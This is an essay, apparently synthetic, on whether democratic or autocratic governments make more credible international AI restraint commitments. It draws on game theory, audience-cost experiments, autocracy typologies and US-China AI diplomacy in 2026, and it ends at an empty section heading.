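# Regime type and the credibility of international AI safety commitments

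## What would make a promise to restrain AI credible?

A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because the promiser will still have an interest in keeping it later, or will be unable to break it. Political scientists use the idea to explain why some treaties and ceasefires hold while others collapse. It is now relevant to artificial intelligence because governments have begun to discuss AI restraint commitments, which are promises to limit the development or use of AI, for example by capping training runs, testing models before release or pausing work. The United States and China lead the field, so an agreement that left out either country would do little to restrain AI. One is a democracy and the other a one-party state, and each has reasons to doubt the other's promises.

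Scholars disagree about whether a country's political system affects the credibility of its promises. Some argue that democracies make more believable promises because voters, courts and journalists can punish a leader who breaks one. Others reply that democracies change leaders and policies every few years, and that a party which expects to rule for decades may be a steadier partner. "Credible" can refer to several properties of a promise, and the two sides often mean different ones.

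### Why restraint depends on belief

Suppose two governments, A and B, each choose between restraining their AI development and racing ahead. The payoffs below are illustrative, with A's first in each pair.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two states, A and B, face a prisoner's dilemma over whether to race or restrain their AI development. If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by restraining. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so both race and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both restrained. A promise from B does not help, even if A believes it completely, because A would still do better by racing. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing.

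The security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950, describes how states can end up less safe even when none of them wants an advantage. A state arms to protect itself, and its neighbours arm too because they cannot tell whether it is preparing to attack. For example, mutual restraint might be worth 4 to each government, racing alone 3, mutual racing 1, and restraining alone 0. Racing alone might be worth less than mutual restraint perhaps because an uncontrolled AI system would threaten its maker as well. Each government then prefers to restrain if the other does. If government A thinks government B will restrain with probability p, restraining is worth 4p to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Restraining is better only when p is above one half. Two governments that both sincerely want restraint will therefore still race if each thinks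 the other is more likely to race than to restrain.

Public statements in 2026 fit both the prisoner's dilemma and the security dilemma. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition". President Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins with AI wins", which is prisoner's dilemma reasoning. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in September and warned in the same announcement that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, which is closer to the security dilemma. Officials within a single government may well disagree about which dilemma they face, so a workable agreement probably has to make cheating less attractive and also give each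 side reason to trust the other.

### Four questions in one word

A rival that doubts a promise of restraint may be doubting whether the government means it. A state can sign an agreement in order to slow its competitor while its own laboratories carry on. Intentions are hard to observe, and leaders often give mixed signals about them. At the White House in September, Trump agreed to an alert system for AI incidents but also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

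Even if a leader sincerely promises to restrain AI, successors may not keep the promise. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the next president may disagree with him. Xi Jinping, China's leader, has no fixed end to his rule, which removes one source of uncertainty. But Xi could still change course, and nobody outside the top of the Communist Party knows who will succeed him or on what terms.

Even a sincere and durable government may fail to make its own agencies and firms comply. Private companies build most of the leading AI models in both countries. Militaries and intelligence services also have their own projects, and the officials negotiating an agreement sometimes know little about them.

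A promise is also more credible if others could detect a breach. Satellites can spot a missile test, but a training run happens inside a data centre and looks from outside much like any other heavy use of computers. Verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement, is therefore harder for AI than for many weapons, though monitoring chips and data centres may narrow the gap.

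A state can do well on one of these properties and badly on another. A one-party government might control its firms tightly but be nearly impossible to observe. A democracy might leak so constantly that cheating is hard to hide, yet reverse its policy after the next election. If so, there is no single answer to which kind of government is more credible, and evidence about one property should not be treated as evidence about the others.

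### Regime type, and where the two countries fall

Regime type means the way a country chooses, constrains and removes its rulers. In a democracy, rulers win office in competitive elections and can lose it the same way. Autocracy covers every other kind of government, and these have little in common. The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz divide autocracies into party-based, personalist, military and monarchical regimes. In a party-based autocracy, a ruling party controls office and policy and may be able to remove the leader. In a personalist autocracy, one leader controls appointments and the security services, so elites cannot easily remove him. The distinction matters for promises because a leader whom colleagues can remove is accountable to them.

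V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg that asks country experts to score political institutions, uses a different, four-step scale. Closed autocracies have no multiparty elections for the national leadership. Electoral autocracies hold such elections, but they are not free and fair. Electoral democracies hold free and fair multiparty elections, and liberal democracies also have courts, legislatures and civil liberties strong enough to constrain the executive.

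V-Dem classes China as a closed autocracy. It long classed the United States as a liberal democracy, but its 2026 report, which covers 2025, downgraded the country to an electoral democracy after its scores for checks on the president fell steeply. This complicates using the United States as the standard case of democratic credibility, because much of the argument for a democratic advantage depends on those checks.

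China is also hard to place among types of autocracy. For decades after Mao Zedong's death it was the leading example of party-based rule, with collective leadership and regular turnover at the top. But the legislature abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, and Xi took a third term as party leader in 2022. Scholars disagree about how far the country has since moved towards personalist rule. The party still runs the state, but it is unclear whether it could remove Xi.

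Two countries are weak evidence for claims about all democracies and autocracies. The United States and China differ in wealth, alliances, access to advanced chips and position in the AI race, as well as in regime type. If one proved the more reliable partner, comparing the two alone could not show that regime type was the reason. Research across many countries provides more cases, but most of those countries are not great powers bargaining over a technology that both sides regard as decisive.

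### When would a government comply?

A simple condition shows where regime type could make a difference. Suppose a government gains G if it cheats on an agreement unseen. If others catch it in time, it loses that gain and pays a cost C. Write d for the probability that others do catch it in time. The average return from cheating is then

(1 − d) × G − d × C

and the government complies when this is below zero. Rearranging gives the compliance condition:

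d > G / (G + C)

If G = 100, a government that would lose 50 complies only when d is above 100/150, or about 0.67. A government that would lose 100 complies when d is above 100/200, or 0.5. The second government needs less monitoring because it has more to lose.

The definition includes "in time" because catching a violator after it has built an overwhelming lead does not take the gain away. Late detection therefore counts as no detection. Arms control specialists call it breakout when a party leaves or violates an agreement and gains a large advantage before others can respond. The larger the gain from breakout, the higher d must be. Deterrence also depends on the would-be cheat's own estimate of the chance of detection, so even an excellent monitoring system will not deter cheating if the other side does not know about it.

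Regime type could affect C, though only the domestic part of C depends on it directly. Democratic leaders may face audience costs, the political punishment for saying one thing to other states and then doing another, and domestic courts may impose further penalties. Party elites in an autocracy may also punish their leader. But a large part of C comes from abroad, through sanctions, lost trade or a rival that resumes racing, and these penalties fall on a violator whatever its form of government.

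Regime type could also affect d, the probability that cheating is detected. Journalists, legislators, whistleblowers and company filings all make concealment harder in an open society. Suppose both governments face costs of 100, so that each complies only if d is above 0.5, and suppose that outsiders would catch the open state with probability 0.7 and the closed one with probability 0.4. Only the open state would comply, and if it can work this out, it has no reason to sign. The closed state then loses an agreement it might have wanted, through no fault in its intentions.

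With the original numbers, regime type affects whether a government complies only when d is between 0.5 and 0.67. At d = 0.6, for example, the government with domestic political costs of 50 gains 10 on average by cheating, while the government with costs of 100 loses 20. Above 0.67 both comply, and below 0.5 both cheat.

The condition treats a state as a single calculating actor, but a company or military agency has its own gain from cheating (G) and its own cost if caught (C), and these may be very different from the government's. A successor may also value both differently. The condition therefore deals fairly directly with whether others would see a breach, but it addresses sincerity only in the sense that a government with little to gain needs little watching. Applying it to durability and control requires specifying whose G and C are being compared.

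### What the United States and China have agreed

The current round of AI diplomacy began in May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed the agreement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held the first dialogue in September as part of the existing trade talks, according to a commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments published their accounts of what they had agreed.

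*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the White House's wording beside that of China's State Council, the country's cabinet, and the two accounts nearly match. Both describe a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a bilateral channel for communication about incidents. The White House wrote that the countries had "established" the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". The State Council wrote that the two sides agreed on its establishment, with the next exchange "in November 2026". The more curious difference is the name. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said that both sides had agreed to adopt that term. The State Council called it the AI Dialogue and used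 "AI" throughout. Perhaps Chinese officials regarded the new name as a courtesy to Trump rather than a commitment. The difference is minor, but it shows that two governments can finish the same talks with different ideas of what they promised.

Neither government defined an incident, and Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear what notice each side would give the other. The full Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), covers the AI dialogue and channel in three sentences, as its seventh item. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, as writing soon afterward that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global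 governance".

The two sides appear to have wanted somewhat different things from the November exchange. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American preparations, said on 10 November that he expected them to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary did not list those subjects. An unofficial Chinese agenda appeared in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November US-China AI dialogue discuss?"), a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. It proposed a shared grading of AI risks, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and a way of dealing with a side that fails to report. The last proposal is the closest to enforcement in the public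 discussion, but it is a commentator's suggestion and not a government's offer.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent announced what sounded like a firmer result. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne that also mentioned unspecified "other safeguards". But during the interview Bessent applied the rule at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to "major" military operations. The difference is large because most uses of AI in war, from sorting intelligence to choosing targets, fall short of launching a major operation.

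The Chinese account is less detailed. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against the security risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". The report doesn't mention military decisions or an agreement about them. Bessent may still be right, since Chinese summaries often leave things out, and Xi and Joe Biden had already affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But for now only one side has described the military understanding, and at the end of the month neither had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

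It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place, because no public account of a dedicated session had appeared by early December. In October, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson declined to give a date and referred the question to "the competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* ("When will the first meeting of the US-China AI dialogue mechanism take place?"). On 17 November the governments had still announced no separate date. A week later, after the Shenzhen summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?") had Gilad Abiri still describing the exchange as set for November. Bessent had said before the summit that it would advance the dialogue, so officials may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange.

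Neither government has published anything that limits AI development or provides for verification. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes the dialogue as involving no commitment to slow down. The incident channel has some value, since a warning could stop one side from mistaking a malfunction for an attack. But as Abiri argued, it is used only after something has gone wrong, and what developers must do before release remains open. The military understanding is closer to a real restraint, but it is weak under the compliance condition because an outside observer has almost no way to tell whether a person approved a strike or merely watched a machine carry it out. With d near zero, even a very large C would not deter a government that saw an advantage in cheating.

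## Do leaders pay at home for breaking a promise of restraint?

Voters may supply part of C, which is what a government loses if others catch it cheating. The theory of how they might do so was first developed to explain war scares. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition in which two leaders decide at each moment whether to attack, escalate or back down. A leader who backs down incurs audience costs, which rise as the public confrontation goes on. Without these costs, a rival would learn very little from a threat, because a leader who has no intention of fighting can make the same threat as one who is ready to fight.

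The penalty makes a threat informative, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a leader wants a prize worth 10 but would lose 20 by going to war over it. The leader could bluff by threatening war and backing down if the rival resists. The rival gives way half the time. If voters impose a penalty of 4 for backing down, the bluff is worth (0.5 × 10) − (0.5 × 4), or 3, so the leader will try it. With a penalty of 15, the bluff is worth −2.5, so the leader won't. A rival who knows about the larger penalty can infer that a leader who makes the threat probably means it.

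The threat may also make a previously unwilling leader willing to fight. If the loss from war were 8 instead of 20, the leader would still rather concede the prize quietly than fight. After a public threat, though, backing down means a loss of 15 and fighting a loss of 8, so the leader fights. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, called this tying hands and contrasted it with sinking costs, such as the expense of mobilising troops, which a leader incurs whatever happens next.

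In Fearon's 1994 model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Fearon expected democracies to have the stronger audiences, though other scholars dispute this. He also suggested that democracies' clearer signals might ease the security dilemma between them.

### From threats to promises

None of this clearly applies to a promise not to build something. Fearon's 1997 article covers commitments as well as threats. But Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, note that scholars generally treat threats and promises differently and concentrate on statements made during a crisis. A government would make an AI restraint commitment in calmer conditions, perhaps years before the temptation to break it.

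Voters may also never learn that a leader has broken an AI limit. They can see when a president threatens to send troops and then doesn't, but a training run can be kept secret. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs depend on a free press, because the public otherwise has no reliable way to learn how a leader's policy turned out. Even a free press can miss what happens inside a data centre. If a leader expects voters to find out one time in five, a penalty of 15 averages only 3. Audience costs should therefore do more to stop a leader from openly abandoning a limit than from secretly breaking it.

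Breaking a limit also gives a leader a more capable AI system, which some voters will want, whereas backing down from a threat brings no such gain.

### What the experiments found

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) produced the first direct evidence that audience costs exist. Survey respondents read about a foreign country invading its neighbour. Some read that the American president said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that the president threatened to intervene and then did nothing. The invasion went ahead either way, but disapproval of the president was 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. The penalty was larger when the president had escalated further before retreating, and especially clear among politically active citizens.

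The experiment has a weakness that matters for AI. Chaudoin (2012), in a draft of *Promises or Policies?* (published in 2014), pointed out that the two presidents differed in policy as well as in consistency. A dovish respondent might have disapproved of the president for making a threat at all, and a hawkish one for not sending troops, rather than for being inconsistent. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, noted that Tomz had not compared the penalty with the political damage from going to war, so it was hard to tell whether the penalty would change a leader's decision.

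Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) came closest to testing restraint in *Backing Out or Backing In?* They kept Tomz's invasion story but added a president who promises to stay out and then sends troops. They recruited 2,226 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to six versions. In two versions, the president explained the reversal by citing new information that military experts agreed with.

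| What the president said | What the president did | Approval | Approval when the president cited new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will stay out | Stayed out | 51% | – |
| Will send troops | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Will send troops | Sent troops | 53% | – |
| Will stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

The president lost 22 points for backing out of a threat, compared with staying out all along, and 12 points for sending troops after promising to stay out, compared with sending them as threatened. So people punished a broken promise of restraint, but roughly half as much as a broken threat. The 12-point estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 19, and the sample was young, with 86% under 44, compared with 44% of American adults.

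The follow-up questions help to explain the gap. Empty threats and broken promises to stay out both raised the share of respondents who thought other countries would doubt future American promises by more than 30 points. But the share who called the president incompetent rose by more than 30 points after an empty threat and by only 8 after a broken promise. Respondents recognized that breaking the promise hurt the country's credibility, but mostly didn't hold it against the president. If voters care more about a leader's competence than about the country's reputation, as *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) argues from a separate study, leaders have less to fear at home from breaking a promise of restraint.

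Levy and colleagues offer another possible and more encouraging explanation. Respondents may have taken the promise to stay out to mean "not for now", because it had no conditions attached, while the threat named the act that would trigger it. A cap on training runs with a stated number and date would be harder to read that way. The penalty for breaking it might be more than 12 points, though nobody has tested this.

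Trade agreements are closer to AI limits in that they restrict something many people at home would like to do. Chaudoin told about 3,500 Mechanical Turk respondents that the president had restricted imports of metal brackets to protect a fictional American manufacturer. Approval was 68.8% among those who read no argument against the restrictions and 58.0% among those who read that the restrictions violated free trade agreements and that Europe would sue.

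That fall of 10.8 points came mostly from people who neither favoured nor opposed free trade, whose approval dropped by 14 points. Approval fell by 5 points among free traders, who already disliked the policy, and by 6 among protectionists, who liked it enough to support it anyway. Neither change was statistically significant. Even the 14-point drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, so the contrast between the groups is less certain than the figures suggest. A placebo argument, which said only that the restrictions would have "adverse consequences", lowered approval in the same undecided group by 7.6 points. Some of the apparent loyalty to treaties may therefore be a reaction to hearing any objection to the policy.

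The evidence from climate pledges is more hopeful. Tingley and Tomz (2019), in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, asked Americans to imagine that their government either had or had not joined the Paris Agreement, which lets each country choose its own target and sets no penalty for missing it. The main experiment, with 2,230 respondents, tested a pledge to cut emissions by 25% within ten years, at a cost of $32 a month to the average household. When the alternative was doing nothing, the pledge raised support for the 25% cut from 64% to 78%. When the alternative was a cheaper cut of 10%, the pledge raised support from 36% to 65%.

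The pledge also raised support among Republicans, the group least inclined to agree with it. Their support for the 25% cut over inaction rose from 46% to 66%, a larger change than among Democrats. This seems to conflict with Chaudoin's finding, although people who belong to a party don't necessarily have firm views on a given policy. The survey's wording may also have contributed, because respondents who read about the pledge also read which options would honour it and which would violate it, a clearer reminder than real voters usually get.

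The size of the pledge mattered as well. A promise to cut by only 10% reduced the share of people who preferred the 25% cut to the 10% cut, from 36% to 28%, apparently because it made the smaller cut look sufficient. A generous cap on AI training might likewise make every run below it seem acceptable. But Tingley and Tomz measured which policy people preferred, not whether they would turn against a leader who broke the pledge.

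### The historians' objection

If voters punish inconsistency, there should be leaders who made a clear threat, failed to carry it out and suffered for it. Snyder and Borghard searched the crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders usually left themselves a way out, as the Eisenhower administration did when it promised to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing". *Going Private*, a study of American conduct in crises from 1946 to 1994, similarly found that when national interests were modest, presidents were less likely to speak publicly about an adversary unless they were confident of winning a fight.

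The Suez crisis of 1956 is the clearest exception, because Britain and France issued an ultimatum. They demanded that Egypt let their forces occupy positions along the canal and threatened to intervene if it refused. Egypt refused, British and French forces attacked, and within days American financial pressure made them stop. Yet in a poll taken just after the ceasefire, 53% of British respondents agreed with how Prime Minister Anthony Eden had handled the situation. Eden resigned two months later because of his health, and his party increased its majority at the next election. The opposition had attacked the use of force from the beginning and did not complain when it ended. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed a fight punished its leader for failing to start one.

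Marc Trachtenberg's 2012 historical study is sceptical on similar grounds. According to Slantchev's reply, *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* (2012), the study's claims include that opponents ignore the commitments leaders do make and that other factors explain the outcomes of crises better than audience costs do. Slantchev objects that Trachtenberg overlooked two decades of development in the theory and that many of his cases are unpersuasive.

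A more general reply is that a leader who expects heavy punishment at home for an empty threat will not make one, so historians will mostly find empty threats where the punishment was light. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, traced a related debate, over whether deterrent threats ever succeed, to the same problem, which is that states choose which disputes to enter. Snyder and Borghard accept part of this argument but think it is insufficient, because leaders are sometimes caught bluffing and we can look at what happened to them.

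*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* tries to avoid the problem by using a statistical model in which leaders anticipate the penalty and act accordingly. Its estimates suggest that countries with higher audience costs start more disputes, because their opponents expect them to stand firm, but also face fewer challenges. This supports the theory only indirectly, and only if leaders reason roughly as the model assumes. The selection argument probably explains why punishment is rare, but not why the leaders at Suez, who ran the risk, were not punished.

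The historians' point about vagueness already applies to the agreements between the United States and China on AI incidents and military decisions. Their terms are so vague that voters could not easily tell whether a leader had broken them.

### "They cheated" and "they are winning"

The results on new information suggest that voters would mostly accept a president's decision to lift an agreed cap on the size of training runs if the president told them that China had cheated. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, the same kind of explanation cut the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint from 12 points to a statistically insignificant 2. The military experts in the experiment's story did not contradict the president, and AI researchers might. But their public dissent might not restore much of the penalty, because a follow-up survey found that new intelligence reduced it even without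 any mention of expert agreement.

Voters would be wrong to punish every departure from a limit. If each side promised restraint only as long as the other kept to it, a president who responds to real cheating has broken no promise, and punishing the response would encourage the rival to cheat. But a president who just wants to be free of the cap has good reason to make the same accusation, and the evidence would probably be classified. Tingley and Tomz leave open whether people still feel bound by a pledge when other countries break theirs. None of these experiments included an accusation that might be false.

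"They are winning" is a weaker excuse, since any limit carries the risk that someone else will get ahead, and the president knew that when agreeing to it. Voters might still accept the excuse. Those who had always wanted the United States to lead in AI would resemble Chaudoin's protectionists, who barely reacted to news of a broken agreement. Voters without settled views might react more strongly, but a president's warning about China could settle their views quickly.

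Polls showing support for an AI pause or treaty cannot answer this question, because they measure support for the policy rather than disapproval of a leader who breaks a promise. Suppose 70% of people favour a cap on training runs. A president who never promised a cap and allows larger runs has an approval rating of 35%, while one who promised a cap and then allows the same runs has 30%. The audience cost is the 5-point difference, which is much smaller than the 70% support might suggest. To measure it, a survey would have to vary whether the president made the promise while holding the policy constant, and then vary the excuse for breaking it.

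The 70% would still matter to a rival as a sign of what voters want, which has little to do with consistency. Before the Suez ultimatum expired, the Labour opposition had come out against using force. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, watched film of an anti-war rally in Trafalgar Square and dropped his plans to go into hiding and fight as a guerrilla. Nasser was judging whether the British wanted a war, and there is no evidence that he considered what they would do to a prime minister who backed down. Chinese officials could judge an American AI limit in the same way. They would learn more from seeing whether both parties and their voters wanted the limit for its own sake than from estimating how much approval a president would lose by breaking it.

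That estimate would be difficult to make in any case. A president in a final term has less to fear from voters than one seeking re-election, and any president might accept a 12-point fall in approval for a large enough lead in AI.

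## Are democratic leaders easier to hold to their word than autocratic ones?

If the threat of punishment at home makes a leader's word believable, democracies seem to have an advantage. Voters can help remove a president at no personal risk, whereas removing a dictator may take a conspiracy, and conspirators who fail often go to prison or die. A rival who knows this should find a democratic leader's public statements easier to believe.

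Competition between parties may add to the advantage. *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (Schultz 1998) models a crisis in which a government and an opposition party each declare publicly whether they support using force, and a rival state draws conclusions from both declarations. The opposition wants to win the next election, so it has little reason to endorse a threat it expects to end badly.

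Suppose a rival thinks a threat is equally likely to be genuine or a bluff, and that the opposition would endorse 80% of genuine threats but only 30% of bluffs. If the opposition endorses the threat, the chance that it is genuine rises from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.15), or about 73%. If the opposition refuses, the chance falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.35), or about 22%. An autocrat who can make every public figure endorse any threat gains no credibility from their endorsements, because they would endorse a bluff too.

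Schultz's *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?* (1999) compared the view that democratic institutions help by informing rivals with the view that they mainly constrain leaders by making war politically costly. If constraint mattered most, rivals should resist democracies' threats more often, because they would expect democratic leaders to be reluctant to fight. Schultz found that they resisted less often, which favours the informing view, but Fearon's theory of audience costs would predict this too. Party competition could also matter for AI, since an opposition party that learned the government had broken a limit would have a reason to publicise it. But elections alone may not be enough. In *Looking for Audience Costs in all the Wrong Places* (2014), Potter and Baum used 35 years of military disputes and found that the credibility of a democracy's threats depends on its electoral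 institutions and the public's access to the media. They concluded that voters need both a robust opposition and widespread media to find out about a leader's failures abroad.

### How party officials can punish a leader

The political scientist Jessica Weeks replied in 2008 that most autocrats are more vulnerable than this argument assumes. A party committee or a group of generals can also punish a leader. Weeks argued that any domestic audience can impose audience costs if three conditions hold. Its members must be able and willing to coordinate against the leader. They must think that backing down from a threat is worse than never having made it. Foreign governments must be able to see that the leader is at risk.

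Coordinating against a leader is difficult because no official wants to act alone. Suppose an official would gain 10 from a successful plot and 4 from staying out, but would lose 20 if the plot failed, because the leader controls the secret police. The official should join only if the chance of success is above 80%. If the party controls the police collectively and he would lose only 2 from a failed plot, the threshold drops to 50%. But if the official owes his job to the leader and would probably lose it under a successor, even a successful plot might be worth only 3 to him. He will then stay out even if the plot is certain to succeed.

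Weeks argues that the Soviet Union after Stalin met all three conditions. The officials who removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 waited until they had the support of the KGB and of majorities in the party's leading bodies. Khrushchev had no police force of his own to uncover the plot, and nearly all the top officials kept their positions after he fell. Foreigners could also see that he was vulnerable. *The Times* of London had reported 18 months before his removal that he was said to be facing a crisis. In North Korea, by contrast, Kim Il Sung once purged 17 of the 26 members of the Politburo and gave many senior posts to his relatives, so outsiders had no reason to think anyone could punish him.

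Weeks saw no reason why party elites should care less than voters about a leader's competence or the country's reputation. That may be true of threats, but it is less clear for promises to restrain AI. Party elites would be more likely than voters to know about a secret training run, so they might be better placed to punish the leader for it. But some of them would probably have approved the run and others might think it good policy, and officials who want their leader to cheat won't punish him for it, however well they can coordinate.

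### The dispute over the data

Weeks tested the argument on 1,582 military disputes from 1946 to 1999. For each one, the data recorded whether the target answered a threat or use of force with military action of its own. A target that believes the challenger will follow through should resist less often. Democracies did meet less resistance than all autocracies taken together, but the difference disappeared when Weeks separated the autocracies by type. These are the estimates after accounting for relative power, geography, alliances and the issue in dispute:

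| Type of government making the challenge | Estimated chance that the target resists |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy | about 27% |
| Party-based autocracy | about 27% |
| Monarchy in which the ruling family shares power | about 27% |
| Military regime | about 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist autocracy | 48% |

The estimate for military regimes is too uncertain to distinguish them from democracies. New democracies do badly even though they hold elections, and Weeks's explanation was that outsiders cannot yet tell whether their leaders will obey the new rules. The pattern persisted when Weeks left out countries with many disputes, including China and the United States. Among the regimes that are not personalist, a challenger's share of military power did not predict resistance, which is evidence against the explanation that personalist regimes meet more resistance because their armies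 are weaker. Personalist leaders may also be less willing to fight, which would make their threats less believable regardless of whether their officials could punish them.

*The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (Downes and Sechser, 2012) examined the data sets that researchers had used most often to show a democratic advantage and found that they contained few successful threats by democracies. Many of the disputes involved no threat at all. For example, if one country's navy seizes another's fishing boat and the second country sends no warships, the data record no resistance, although nobody has demanded anything or given way. Downes and Sechser then examined 210 explicit military threats and found that those made by democracies succeeded no more often than those made by other states.

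Their criticism weakens the case for a democratic advantage, but it also weakens Weeks's estimates, which relied on the same measure of resistance. The logic of Weeks's three conditions doesn't depend on those estimates. Still, the claim that party-based autocracies do as well as democracies has less evidence behind it than the table suggests.

### What rivalry does to audience costs

In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) tried to estimate the size of audience costs. They followed 179 pairs of countries month by month from 1993 to 2007 and used the model described earlier, in which leaders anticipate punishment at home. They inferred each country's audience costs from its behavior in disputes, without assuming that democracies have higher ones. The estimates have no natural unit, so they are meaningful only in comparison with one another.

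Democracies had higher audience costs than autocracies on average, but a country's democracy score was only weakly related to its audience costs. Among countries that were not clearly autocratic, average audience costs were 17 for those with a directly elected leader and no international rival, and 14 for those with a rival, a group that includes the United States but also Russia and Iran. Among autocracies, the average was 12 where the law provided a way to remove the leader, as in China, and about 8 where it did not, as in Saudi Arabia. The estimates also supported Weeks on one point, that personalist leaders have lower audience costs than democratic ones.

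The United States and China are rivals, so the figures for countries with rivals matter most for an AI agreement. Average audience costs are 14 for democracies with rivals and 12 for autocracies with rivals, a much smaller difference than that between 17 and 8. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest that voters give leaders more freedom when dealing with a rival. A president who broke an AI limit to keep up with China might well benefit from the same attitude. However, the model measures the cost of backing down in a military dispute, and breaking an AI limit would be closer to escalating one.

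The 12 is also a poor guide to China today. The data end in 2007, five years before Xi became party leader. China is in the higher group of autocracies because its law provides for the removal of the leader. The legislature still has the legal power to remove the president, but few people expect it to try. Weeks's argument depends on whether officials would dare to use such a power, which cannot be judged from the written rule.

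### What a rival's public believes

A penalty for breaking a promise makes the promise more credible only if the other side expects the penalty. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) tested whether people in a threatened country recognise the penalty that a foreign leader would face at home for backing down. They registered their design in advance and recruited 1,404 Americans in October 2025 to read about a dispute in 2035 over an American military base abroad. In some versions, a foreign leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, while in others the leader made no threat. The researchers also varied whether the foreign country was a democracy or a dictatorship.

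Respondents expected the foreign public to think worse of a leader who had made an empty threat, and regime type made little difference. The share who expected the public to approve was 27.1 percentage points lower for a democratic leader and 30.0 points lower for a dictator. Regime type also made little difference to whether respondents believed the threat. A threat raised the share who expected an attack by 21.8 points when it came from a democracy and by 23.7 points when it came from a dictatorship. Neither difference between the regimes was statistically significant.

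The experiment is evidence that ordinary Americans do not see a large democratic advantage, but it could have missed a small one. A rough calculation from the reported results suggests that respondents could have expected a penalty as much as seven points larger for democratic leaders. More importantly, Takei and colleagues asked whether the foreign public would disapprove, and people can disapprove of a dictator without being able to do anything about it. The survey also did not distinguish between party-based and personalist dictatorships. Diplomats and intelligence analysts, who know more about the other government, might draw distinctions that the respondents did not.

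*Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations* (2020), by Susan Hyde and Elizabeth Saunders, offers a way to reconcile these findings with the older view. Institutions give every government a default level of constraint, usually higher in democracies, but leaders can move away from it. A president can avoid scrutiny by acting in secret, and a dictator can deliberately expose himself to pressure at home. The two may therefore be equally constrained in a particular case, but changing their level of constraint carries different risks for each. A dictator who invites pressure may lose control of it, which helps explain why dictators do not do so more often.

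This is a reasonable argument that regime type matters, but it is less reassuring about AI than about many other subjects. Training runs and military uses of AI are easy to keep secret, so a president could probably escape the default more easily than when sending troops abroad.

### Who could punish Xi?

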